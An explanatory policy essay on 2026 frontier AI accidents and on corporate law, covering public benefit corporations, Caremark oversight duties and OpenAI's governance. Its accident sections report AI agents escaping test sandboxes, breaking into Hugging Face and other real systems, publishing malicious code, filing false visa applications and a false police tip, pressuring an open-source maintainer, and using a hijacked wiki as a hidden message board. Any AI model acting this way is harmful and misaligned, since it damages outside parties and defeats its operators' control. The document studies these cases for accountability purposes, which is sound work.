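# Public-interest duties for AI companies and mandatory reporting of frontier AI accidents

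## AI accidents in 2026 and how outsiders learned of them

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task by acting on a computer, for example by running code, searching the web or filling in forms, without a person approving each step. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had given these agents a hard cybersecurity test and meant to keep them off the internet during it. They got online anyway and looked for the answers. From July 11 they ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, eventually dozens of them, and obtained a limited amount of private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. OpenAI had not asked the agents to do any of this and did not notice for more than a week.

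The breach is the best known of a series of accidents in 2026 at frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In most of them the developer was in a position to know first, but in several the public heard from someone else, such as a prime minister or a police department. Public duties for the directors of AI companies and legal requirements to report accidents are now under debate as ways to change that. Both proposals rely on claims about what developers knew, when they knew it and whom they told.

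Hugging Face was the first to disclose the July incident, announcing on July 16 that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that the company had already contacted law enforcement without knowing whose agent it was. Its staff had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, but Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that they still could not tell which model was behind them.

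*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that a security alert on July 19 led OpenAI staff to the agents, staff linked them to the Hugging Face incident on July 20, and the company told Hugging Face and the public on July 21. Hugging Face had publicly reported the attack five days earlier and could describe the attacker in detail, but could not name it until OpenAI's disclosure.

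OpenAI could have known sooner, because its agents first found a way onto the internet on May 26, more than six weeks before the breach, and an internal team noticed some of this in late May. When the agents' traffic knocked out an internal service on July 4, the people leading the response did not understand the cause. They repaired the service and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on. Nearly all of this information comes from OpenAI itself, since the two outside groups that examined the breach were assigned to cover only July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

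The discovery delay is the time from an event to the developer detecting it, and the notification delay is the time from detection to the developer telling the authorities or the people affected. In the Hugging Face case, the discovery delay was nine days, counted from July 11 to the day OpenAI recognized the agents as its own, and the notification delay was one day. This was quick compared with the year's other cases.

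### Other accidents that came to light

On June 18, about three weeks before the Hugging Face breach, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending bypassed the blocks on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complaining that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell his government. OpenAI's own review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

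Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that draws on the Guardian's reporting and OpenAI's statement, gives the fullest timeline. OpenAI discovered the incident in mid-August, while reviewing old training and testing activity because of Hugging Face. On September 10 it sent five paragraphs to a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, and an official read them the next day. The agency alerted Australia's signals intelligence service on September 15 but didn't ask OpenAI for details until September 22, so the agency was slow too. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating before providing a detailed account, but conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

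OpenAI's public announcement led Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to find its first cases. Two days after the announcement, Anthropic began searching the records of 141,006 test runs, and by the next day it had found that Claude had broken into the real systems of three organizations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) traces the cause to a misunderstanding with Irregular, a firm that builds security tests for AI developers. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but it did have access. In one case, Claude got into a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, it published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems.

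In August, while assembling records for an outside review, Anthropic found a fourth break-in, from January, that its first search had missed. It then expanded the search to about 481 million transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model did and wrote, and found nothing else as serious.

A further search for milder misbehavior found the cases that Anthropic reported in October. Claude models had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on the US State Department's live website, and the department processed none of them. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) links the applications to a test in which the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form, could not load it, and found the real one. Anthropic did not name the agency. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip about an unsolved homicide to a Philadelphia police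 website, claiming to have seen someone who matched a description. A spam filter stopped the tip before any investigator read it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*.

Google's case looks much like Anthropic's. During a test that Irregular ran in May, Google's Gemini model got into three companies' systems, guessing a password for one and using credentials from public online records for the others. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Irregular told the affected developers about the problem in late July, and that Google confirmed its case only after the Wall Street Journal published it in September. Google had seen no need to announce it because Gemini stopped itself each time, which Google took to mean that the safeguards had worked. Its head of security engineering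 says in Eastern Eye's *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* that Google made sure the three companies knew. Meta disclosed a similar case and said that it involved neither an escape from a secure environment nor an advanced cyberattack.

The table gives ranges where only a month or part of a month is known. A dash marks a missing date.

| Case | Event | Developer detected it | Developer told those affected | Discovery delay | Notification delay | Who revealed it |
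|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | June 18 | Mid-August | September 10 | About 58 days | About 26 days | Australia's prime minister, September 23 |
| Three organizations (Anthropic) | April onward | July 24 | July 27 | 85 to 114 days for the earliest | 3 days | Anthropic, July 30 |
| Fourth break-in (Anthropic) | January | August | — | 6 to 8 months | — | Anthropic, September |
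| Visa applications (Anthropic) | One in May, 19 in August | Late September | October 8 | 4 to 5 months for the first, 3 to 9 weeks for the rest | 8 to 17 days | The New York Times; the State Department confirmed |
| False police tip (Anthropic) | July 18 | September 28 | October 7 | 72 days | 9 days | Philadelphia police, October 9 |
| Three companies (Google) | May | Late July at the latest | — | At most 13 weeks | — | The Wall Street Journal, September |
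| Meta's case | — | Late July at the latest | — | — | — | Meta |

Some of these dates are uncertain. The notification date for the visa applications comes from PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026), which also places the 19 later applications in August 2025. That year appears to be an error, since HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* gives August 2026, and MeriTalk, citing the New York Times, dates all 20 applications between May and August 2026. Anthropic had still not reached one of its first three organizations when it published.

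Even so, in every case with usable dates for both discovery and notification, discovery took longer, usually much longer. The Philadelphia police called the 81-day delay in their case "unacceptable", and Anthropic did not know there was anything to report for the first 72 of those days. The Medicare case is the closest to an exception, with nearly four weeks between discovery and notification. A legal deadline that starts when the developer detects an event would therefore have covered only the shorter part of most of these delays. Shortening the longer part requires making developers look for such events.

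The detection dates also come from the developers. In August, members of Congress asked Anthropic whether anyone there or at Irregular had noticed odd network traffic before July 23, and who, if anyone, was responsible for reading the network logs. In a follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, they wrote that Anthropic's reply had not addressed the question. If the event at OpenAI is taken to be the agents' first escape onto the internet in May, with the break-in at Hugging Face as a consequence, then people at OpenAI detected it within days, and the company's account of it appeared three months later, on August 26.

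Only Anthropic's four break-ins and Meta's case were first disclosed by the developer. Two further cases also came to light through outsiders. On August 4, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, revealed that agents running on Claude Mythos 5 had targeted real people and organizations during a test. An earlier letter from the Office of Rep. Casar describes the worst incident, in which an agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and invented online profiles to pressure its maintainer. On September 4, an outside report described a swarm of agents that had taken over a little-known German wiki and used it as a message board. OpenAI then confirmed that the models were its own, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

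*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, lists the ways the public learned of the recent cases: independent research and disclosures by AI firms, companies that AI agents had breached, and government evaluators. The list does not include mandatory reports. Other cases may have gone undetected or undisclosed, so no one can say what share of the total the known cases represent.

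### Incidents, near misses and control incidents

Here, an "incident" means an event in which an AI system caused harm or crossed a limit that was there to prevent harm. The visa applications harmed nobody, as far as anyone knows, but they count as an incident because a model left its practice environment and acted on a live government system. Each law on the subject requires developers to report a narrower class of incidents.

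A near miss is an event that could have caused harm or loss of control but did not. Federal guidance of October 2026, which Hoefer summarizes, defines a near miss for AI agents as an event that stopped short of an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Safety engineers value near misses because they are more common than accidents and can be learned from without the harm. A test environment with an open internet connection that a model happens not to use is a near miss, and Irregular's tests may have produced many of these before Claude and Gemini used such a connection.

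Whether the Philadelphia tip counts as an accident or a near miss depends on the definition. The model sent false information to the police, so a limit on its behavior had failed, but a spam filter unconnected to Anthropic kept detectives from pursuing an invented witness. OpenAI's incident in May is similar. It was a near miss for Hugging Face, but agents had already defeated the restrictions on their environment inside OpenAI.

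The federal guidance calls that last kind of event a control incident, meaning one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that defeat the limits its operator has set, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. The guidance is voluntary and comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards, together with the National Security Agency and CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. It distinguishes control incidents, in which the AI system is the source of the trouble, from ordinary cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or information is the target.

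One event can be both a control incident and a cybersecurity incident. When OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems, it was a control incident for OpenAI and a cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face, and each company knew a different part of what had happened. During the following week, the agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, making OpenAI both the source and the target. The guidance excludes cases caused mainly by an outsider's hostile instructions, such as commands hidden in a web page that an agent reads, because those are attacks carried out through the model and need a different remedy.

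Classifying a real event under these categories can take months. In July, Anthropic judged its three break-ins to be closer to an operational failure than a model failure, reasoning that Claude had been told to attack, believed it was in a simulation, and used access that people had left open. By September, Anthropic had withdrawn much of this assessment. It wrote that Claude Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that it was on the real internet and had interpreted that evidence in whatever way let it continue. When researchers replayed the episode with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic added that it should not have relied on Claude's own statements to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

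Google stayed quiet because it had made this kind of judgment, that its model had behaved as it should. If the duty to report depends on the cause of an event, then whether anyone hears of it depends on the developer's first guess about the cause. Anthropic changed its first guess after about six weeks.

Internal use is a developer's own use of a model, including in training, testing and research, before or apart from public release. The Hugging Face breach happened during internal use. According to the companies' accounts, so did every case in the table, counting the tests that Irregular ran for developers. The case that the UK's AI Security Institute revealed did not, because a government body was testing the model. Internal use can involve released products as well as unreleased models. OpenAI never meant to release the research model that drove the Hugging Face breach, and one of Anthropic's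 break-ins also involved an internal research model, but Claude Haiku 4.5 was a released product when it was tested.

Models in internal use often run without the protections in customers' versions, because the tests are meant to show what the model can do without them. When OpenAI repeated its tests afterwards, a model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold once it ran with the public ChatGPT's instructions and software. Rules that apply only from a product's release would not cover the stage at which these accidents occurred.

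### Why the information stays inside

Outsiders struggle to learn of AI accidents mostly because the developer holds the logs. Neither of the two organizations that Anthropic reached in July had noticed a break-in. The Australian government's systems missed the intrusion at Medicare, and Albanese said the investigation would examine why. Philadelphia's filter discarded the tip as spam, so the police had no reason to follow it up. Hugging Face did notice its intruder and had unusually good records of what it had done, but could not determine from them whose agent it was or what the agent had been trying to achieve. Answering those questions requires the transcripts, and only the developer can read 481 million of them. Anthropic used Claude to search them. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those.

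A developer that discloses an accident can quickly draw government scrutiny. Anthropic published its three break-ins on July 30, and members of Congress had sent it a list of questions by August 10. Australia opened an investigation into OpenAI. After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the White House described them as "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems", in a statement quoted in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and head of the White House task force on AI, said of developers whose products hack into websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." Disclosure also carries legal risk. Hoefer points out that a candid report records what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, and that plaintiffs and prosecutors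 would want this information as well as the engineers elsewhere who need it to prevent a repetition.

When a company discloses an AI accident, most of the benefits go to others. OpenAI's announcement of July 21 prompted Anthropic's search, which led to repairs at companies that had not known their systems needed them. Irregular corrected its tests, which made its other clients safer. OpenAI gained little from any of this, though it had given the warning and taken the criticism. An economist would call such warnings a public good and expect companies to provide too few of them.

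The fault in Irregular's tests roughly illustrates what can happen when companies disclose too little. An open connection let Claude out of the test environment in January, and the same thing happened to Anthropic again from April onward and to Google in May. A warning after the January case might have prevented the rest, but nobody had read the January transcripts, so nobody knew there was anything to warn about. The prospect of disclosure may discourage companies from searching their logs at all, which is an earlier effect than the usual argument assumes. The harder a company searches, the more it will find that it has to admit, while a company that doesn't search can honestly say it has nothing to disclose. Anthropic's record looks worse than Meta's in the table partly because Anthropic has described what it searched and how.

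Still, developers disclosed a good deal. Anthropic published three break-ins six days after finding them, when the victims it had reached suspected nothing. OpenAI took one day, although Hugging Face had already made its complaint public and others might have found out anyway. Reputation was one motive, and concern for the people affected was presumably another. Legal compulsion probably mattered less because, as CNA explained in September, no broad US law requires developers to disclose dangerous behavior they find in testing if it has caused no concrete harm.

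Developers know more about their accidents than outsiders do, and though they have disclosed some, they have chosen the timing, scope and wording. Anthropic's October report grouped its cases by type and named no outside organization, partly because some of those affected had asked it not to. The State Department, not Anthropic, supplied the number of visa applications. OpenAI chose to finish its investigation before it wrote to Australia, and Google chose not to make an announcement. Some of these choices had decent reasons, since a fast account can be wrong, as Anthropic's was. But outsiders could not weigh those reasons at the time because they did not know that developers were making these choices.

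A duty to the public would change what a company's directors must weigh. If directors answer only for returns to shareholders, they have little reason to consider the benefit to Hugging Face or to a rival's testers. A duty to the public would require them to give that benefit some weight, and it could also support spending on the search for accidents. Reporting rules change what outsiders know, whatever the directors think. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (NIST, 2026) describes an incident report as a formal notification to a designated government authority about a qualifying event, and distinguishes it from information sharing, the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and governments. Reporting rules cover only events that the law defines and the developer has found. A duty to the public can apply to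 any event, but without reports hardly anyone outside the company can tell whether the directors have honored it.

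## What company law requires of directors

A company's stockholders elect directors to oversee its managers. The law of the state where a company is incorporated sets its directors' duties, even if its offices are elsewhere, and most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware. Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation owe fiduciary duties of care and loyalty to the corporation and its stockholders. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide, and the duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the company rather than for themselves. They owe neither duty to customers or to a business like Hugging Face whose servers an AI agent breaks into.

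Acting for the company mostly means acting for its stockholders' financial benefit. *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (McDonnell and Rozenshtein, 2024) describes this as a norm of shareholder wealth maximization, under which directors should put returns to stockholders first when a decision trades safety against profit. Taken literally, the norm would let an AI company's directors spend money on safety only as far as it pays for itself.

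In practice directors have far more discretion, because courts rarely review whether their decisions were right. Under the business judgment rule, a court presumes that directors decided loyally, in good faith and on an informed basis, and it leaves the decision alone unless a stockholder can rebut one of those presumptions. *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026), a Delaware ruling on aircraft safety, explains that the presumption holds even if the decision turns out badly. Carelessness is also hard to punish, because a breach of the duty of care requires gross negligence, which in Delaware company law means something close to recklessness. Even then, a company's charter can excuse its directors from paying damages.

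A board that delays a product to fix a safety problem can therefore nearly always defend the decision. It can argue that an accident might have driven away customers or led to lawsuits and new regulation, and it does not have to prove that any of this would have happened. McDonnell and Rozenshtein accept that safety-minded managers have this leeway but think other norms and practices still push managers toward profit.

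The leeway stops at the law. Directors may not knowingly have the company break the law, however well it would pay.

### The public benefit corporation statute

Delaware created the public benefit corporation, or PBC, in August 2013, according to Practical Law (2020). Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit arm are both PBCs. The statute, the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, has eight short sections, numbered 361 to 368.

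Under section 361, ordinary corporation law applies to a PBC except where the statute sets different or additional requirements. Stockholders still elect the directors, who owe the usual duties of care and loyalty. Section 368 leaves the law for other corporations unchanged, so the statute provides no basis for requiring an ordinary company to behave like a PBC.

Section 362 requires the company to name at least one specific public benefit in its certificate of incorporation, the founding charter it files with the state. A public benefit is a positive effect, or a reduction of negative effects, on people, communities or interests other than the stockholders in their role as stockholders. The company picks the effect, which can be scientific, medical, environmental or almost anything else. A developer could choose the safe development of AI for everyone's good, and its board could then cite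 that purpose to justify either releasing a medical model early or holding it back.

The main duty, in section 365, is to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of those materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit in the charter. A PBC board must therefore consider outsiders, whereas an ordinary board may consider them when it thinks this helps the company. Hugging Face would presumably count as materially affected by what OpenAI's agents did to it. But the statute doesn't set how much weight each interest gets, so a board that gives stockholders a great deal of weight and outsiders a little has still done some balancing.

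Section 365 also protects directors when they balance these interests. A decision meets their duties if it is informed and disinterested and is "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's stock doesn't by itself make a director conflicted, which matters at companies whose founders sit on the board. If a director has no conflict of interest, a failure to balance doesn't count as disloyalty or bad faith under the rules on damages and indemnification, unless the charter provides that it does. A Delaware charter can waive damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty, so without such a provision, a stockholder who won a balancing suit might get a court order against the decision but would probably get no money from the directors.

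Under section 366, the company must give its stockholders a statement on the public benefit, and on the interests of those affected, at least once every two years. It must include the board's objectives, the standards the board uses to measure progress, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment of success. The board sets the standards, so if it has none for AI agents that escape a test, the statement can omit such escapes. The company does not have to publish the statement unless its charter or bylaws require it to. They may also require more frequent statements or certification by a third party.

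Section 367 limits who can sue over a failure to balance. As of August 2026, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if the shares trade on a national exchange, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth. At a private AI company worth $500 billion, the plaintiffs would need $10 billion in shares. If the company listed on a national exchange, they would need only $2 million, which a pension fund or a well-funded advocacy group could afford. The fund or group would still be suing as a stockholder, and to bring a derivative suit, which is one on the company's behalf, it would generally need to have held shares when the disputed decision was made.

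The public has no standing, meaning no right to bring such a case. Section 367 allows only stockholders to bring one, and under section 365 directors owe no duty to a person merely because the company's conduct affects that person or because that person has an interest in the public benefit. Philadelphia's police department, for example, could not have asked a Delaware court whether Anthropic's directors gave enough weight to the people who receive false tips. Someone harmed by an AI agent may still have a claim against the company under other law, such as negligence, but that claim would concern the harm, and the court would not review how the board balanced competing interests.

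### A profitable release or a three-month delay

Suppose a developer's staff find a flaw that sometimes lets its new model act outside the limits set for it. The board can release the model now or spend three months fixing the flaw, at a cost of $300 million in profit. The staff estimate a 5% chance of a serious accident if the board releases the model now. The accident would do $10 billion of damage to outsiders, and the company would pay for $1 billion of it. The fix would remove the risk.

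An early release would cost the stockholders an expected $50 million (5% of $1 billion), so the delay leaves them $250 million worse off. The expected damage to everyone together is $500 million (5% of $10 billion), so the delay is worth $200 million more than it costs.

An ordinary board may still choose the delay, though it may also release the model without it. The delay would benefit stockholders financially if the accident cost the company more than $6 billion, and a court would not second-guess directors who believed in good faith that lost trust and new regulation could cost that much. Their decision would be harder to defend if they recorded that the delay would never benefit stockholders and that they were choosing it purely for outsiders.

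A PBC board may delay the release and give the real reason. It must consider the $500 million, but it may still release the model, because many people with sound judgment would accept a 5% risk for a product they thought useful. The board would be in more trouble if it had never asked the staff for an estimate, since its decision would then hardly be informed. So the statute does more to make directors find out about a danger than to make them act on it.

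| Question | Ordinary corporation | Public benefit corporation |
|---|---|---|
| May the board delay? | Yes, if it believes in good faith that this serves the company | Yes, and it may do so for the sake of outsiders |
| Must it delay? | No | No, but it must weigh outsiders' interests and the stated benefit |
| Who can challenge an early release? | A stockholder who can show, for example, bad faith, a conflict of interest or gross negligence | The same stockholder; also holders of 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth if listed, for failure to balance |
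| Can affected outsiders enforce the directors' duties? | No | No |
| Does the form require the company to tell the public? | No | No, only its stockholders, at least every two years |

Neither board has the choice if a law forbids the release.

### The duty to have a working reporting system

The example assumes that the staff's estimate reached the board, but warnings can stop at lower levels of a company. At OpenAI, one team's observation in May 2026 did not lead the people handling the July outage to its cause. Delaware law has a separate duty for this problem, which applies to both ordinary corporations and PBCs. It is named after Caremark, a health care company whose stockholders sued its directors in the 1990s.

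Directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings the company's central risks to the board, and must then pay attention to it. Under the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), directors breach this duty if they "utterly failed" to set up any reporting system or controls, or if they set one up and consciously failed to monitor it. In either case, they are liable only if they knew they were not doing their job. That knowledge makes the failure a breach of loyalty, which a charter cannot excuse, and directors can be personally liable. Having to prove knowledge also makes the claim very hard to win, and the judge who first described the claim in 1996 called it "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law".

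The Delaware Supreme Court allowed such a claim to go ahead in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell Creameries, one of the largest American ice cream makers, had a listeria outbreak in early 2015 that killed three people (Atkins and Lockwood, *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill*, 2019). The company recalled every product, shut every plant and laid off more than a third of its workers. A stockholder sued the directors. A lower court dismissed the suit, but the Supreme Court unanimously revived it.

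Although Blue Bell sold food, the complaint alleged that its board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it, and no rule requiring managers to keep directors informed about it. Managers received reports with warning signs before the deaths, but the board's minutes don't mention them. The directors argued that government inspectors already visited the plants. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) reports the court's response that a company can nominally satisfy its inspectors while its directors have no system of their own for monitoring food safety.

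Boeing's stockholders made much the same case after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. They alleged that no board committee was responsible for airplane safety, that the audit committee looked mainly at financial risk, and that employees had no internal way to report safety concerns to the board. The board did not create a safety committee until April 2019, after the second crash. The judge, Morgan Zurn, found the allegations "remarkably similar" to those against Blue Bell. She also let the stockholders pursue a claim that the first crash was a warning and the directors ignored it.

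In each case, the court ruled only that the stockholders had alleged enough to continue, not that any director was liable. Boeing's case then settled for $237.5 million. As part of the settlement, Boeing agreed to create an independent safety committee, put at least three directors with relevant expertise on the board, and separate the posts of chief executive and chair.

The reforms were tested in January 2024, when a panel blew off a 737 MAX at 15,000 feet. Workers had removed four bolts for a repair without recording it and had not put them back. Stockholders sued again, and in August 2026 Zurn dismissed the case. This time the board had discussed safety at every meeting, and its safety committee had met at least 23 times in two and a half years. A reporting channel was supposed to alert the directors to significant safety incidents within 24 hours where practicable. The stockholders listed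 warnings from those reports over 95 pages, but Zurn held that the warnings were too general, too remote from the missing bolts, or already being handled by management. One warning was about workers who wrongly certified manufacturing steps as complete. Managers told the board in 2023 that their efforts to stop this had not yet brought meaningful improvement, but Zurn found that even this was not enough to suggest bad faith.

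The stockholders also objected to production targets they said Boeing could not meet safely. Managers had identified staffing and quality as risks to those targets. Zurn treated the targets as business decisions, much as a court would probably treat the release in the example above.

The oversight duty thus favors directors who maintain a serious reporting system, even when the product fails. Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, advise companies to set up clear channels for reporting problems upward and to keep detailed records of how they respond. Their law firm defended Boeing, so they have reason to like the ruling, but the advice follows from it. The duty gives directors a reason to have the company's logs searched even where fear of disclosure discourages the company from doing so, because directors can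 be liable for deliberate ignorance and extensive reports help to protect them.

The duty exists to protect the company, so it does not require directors to publish what they find. Zurn (2021) acknowledged that the primary victims of the crashes were the dead and their families, but explained that corporate law recognizes "another set of victims", Boeing and its stockholders. The claim belonged to Boeing, which received the $237.5 million. Information must reach the board because directors need it to protect the company, but a board that receives every report and tells nobody outside the company has met the duty.

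Stockholders in the first suit used their right to inspect company records to obtain more than 630,000 pages from Boeing. The public learned a great deal about the company as a result, but only after the crashes. Companies with public investors must also comply with federal securities law. Securities claims about Boeing's statements to investors survived a motion to dismiss, while oversight claims over the same 2024 accident failed in Delaware. But securities law protects people who buy and hold shares, and it benefits people living under a flight path only incidentally.

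It is unclear how far the oversight duty would reach at an AI developer. Food and aircraft safety were both central to the business and subject to outside regulation. Delaware courts distinguish a company's compliance with the law, which directors must oversee, from the ordinary risks of its business, which they may handle as they think best. In a 2022 ruling that Zurn cites, the court noted that no Delaware case had imposed oversight liability solely for a failure to monitor business risk. Without a law on the subject, an agent's escape from its test environment might count as a business risk. If a law required developers to report such escapes, the board would have to make a good-faith effort to see that the company complied, and could not choose to leave them unreported to save money.

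### Do duties to several groups weaken them all?

In *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance*, Bebchuk and Tallarita (2021) call relying on corporate leaders to look after employees, customers and society "inadequate and substantially counterproductive". They are writing about companies in general, but their objections also apply to the PBC statute, which turns a version of this idea into law.

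One danger Bebchuk and Tallarita list is that corporate leaders become more insulated and less accountable. Stockholders can see when a board with one goal fails and vote the directors out, but a board with several goals can defend a failure at one by pointing to another. In the example, directors who release the model can cite the stockholders and the users who want it, and directors who delay can cite everyone else. This makes it harder for stockholders to hold the board to account, without making it easier for anyone else. The other danger, according to the Cornell Law Review's summary of the article, is that "illusory hopes" in corporate leaders would delay reforms that offer real protection. McDonnell and Rozenshtein similarly worry that unusual company structures in AI will lull regulators into doing too little.

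Defenders of the PBC form can reply that stockholders give up very little. They still elect the board, can vote to drop the public benefit, and keep the suits available at an ordinary company and gain one more. Directors of an ordinary company are also less accountable than the objection assumes, because the business judgment rule lets them justify almost anything as good for long-term profit. A PBC's directors can at least state their actual reason, and stockholders can compare it with the purpose in the charter. The duty to balance is also compulsory, whereas at an ordinary company any concern for outsiders depends on the leaders' goodwill.

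There is some evidence that insulated boards need not perform badly. In parts of Europe, especially Denmark, foundations own and run ordinary businesses, and outside stockholders cannot replace the foundation's board. McDonnell and Rozenshtein report that studies generally find that these businesses do about as well financially as comparable companies, often with somewhat less risk. There is less evidence on their benefits to society, but it is also favorable. However, this evidence comes from companies where someone other than investors holds the power, so it is of little use in predicting how a PBC will perform when its investors choose the directors.

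The reply is convincing about stockholders, who lose little, but much weaker about the people an accident harms, because the statute neither lets them sue nor requires the company to report to them. McDonnell and Rozenshtein doubt that benefit corporation status achieves much on its own, since a company can use the public interest as a pretext while it pursues profit. They are more hopeful about arrangements that change who appoints the directors. A director appointed by investors may lose the seat by voting for the $300 million delay, even if the charter permits it.

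## Public-interest duties at OpenAI, Anthropic and their competitors

OpenAI and Anthropic both go further than the PBC statute requires. A charity chooses OpenAI's directors, and a trust chooses most of Anthropic's. OpenAI's charter also forbids directors from considering profit when they decide safety questions. On paper, these arrangements protect directors who vote for a costly delay from investors who oppose it. It is hard to tell whether they changed what either company did in 2026.

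### OpenAI's nonprofit and the failed removal of Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the work people do, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money and capped what investors could earn from it. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary and owed its duties to the mission, so in principle it could put the mission ahead of profit.

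On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Investors had no vote in the decision. But nearly all of the company's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. They had the legal power to dismiss him, but little of the company would have remained if the staff had left.

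OpenAI later proposed to turn the for-profit arm into a PBC that the nonprofit would no longer oversee. Attorneys general could object because they supervise charities. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits. In OpenAI's case, these are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Jennings opened a review in October 2024, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, conducted his own.

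In April 2025, a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned California Attorney General Rob Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI accused them of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus and commitment to its founding principles. By then, under pressure from California and Delaware, OpenAI had agreed to leave the nonprofit in control.

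OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025 and removed the cap on investors' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept around one-quarter of the business, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Bonta told Fortune (2025) that he would not oppose the plan in court, because his office had won concessions on safety and on the use of charitable assets.

### What the attorneys general required

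The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, states those concessions most fully. Its most unusual term requires the PBC's directors to consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, on "safety and security issues".

In the earlier example of a three-month delay, OpenAI's directors would have to ignore the stockholders' $250 million loss, whereas an ordinary PBC board would weigh it. OpenAI's directors could still decide against the delay if they believed that an early release would itself benefit humanity, or that the company needed the revenue to build AGI safely later. The second argument makes profit relevant again as a means to the mission, and an outsider would struggle to distinguish it from the reasoning that the rule forbids.

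The memorandum gives the foundation the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors. The foundation can also remove them, though the terms leave room for someone else to do so too. The PBC needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets or create new stock that can vote for directors. These powers come with a special class of shares, which the foundation's board could give up. The foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or to the loss of its right to appoint directors.

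The foundation's board has a Safety and Security Committee, and a contract must give it "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. The committee can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even if it falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. He sits on the foundation's board but not the PBC's, though he may attend all the PBC's board meetings.

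The memorandum mentions halting releases but not halting training or internal tests, the stage at which the Hugging Face breach occurred. The committee's remit covers safety practices in developing models, so it may well have power over training and internal tests too. The contract would probably settle this, but OpenAI has not published it.

These terms allow the attorney general to go to court on the public's behalf, while the PBC statute gives the public no such representative. The memorandum sends disputes to the San Francisco Superior Court, and neither side can end the agreement alone. OpenAI must publish a report on progress toward its mission at least once a year, and its senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's staff every quarter. But the memorandum gives the attorney general no special access to news of accidents and does not require OpenAI to report incidents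 to the state.

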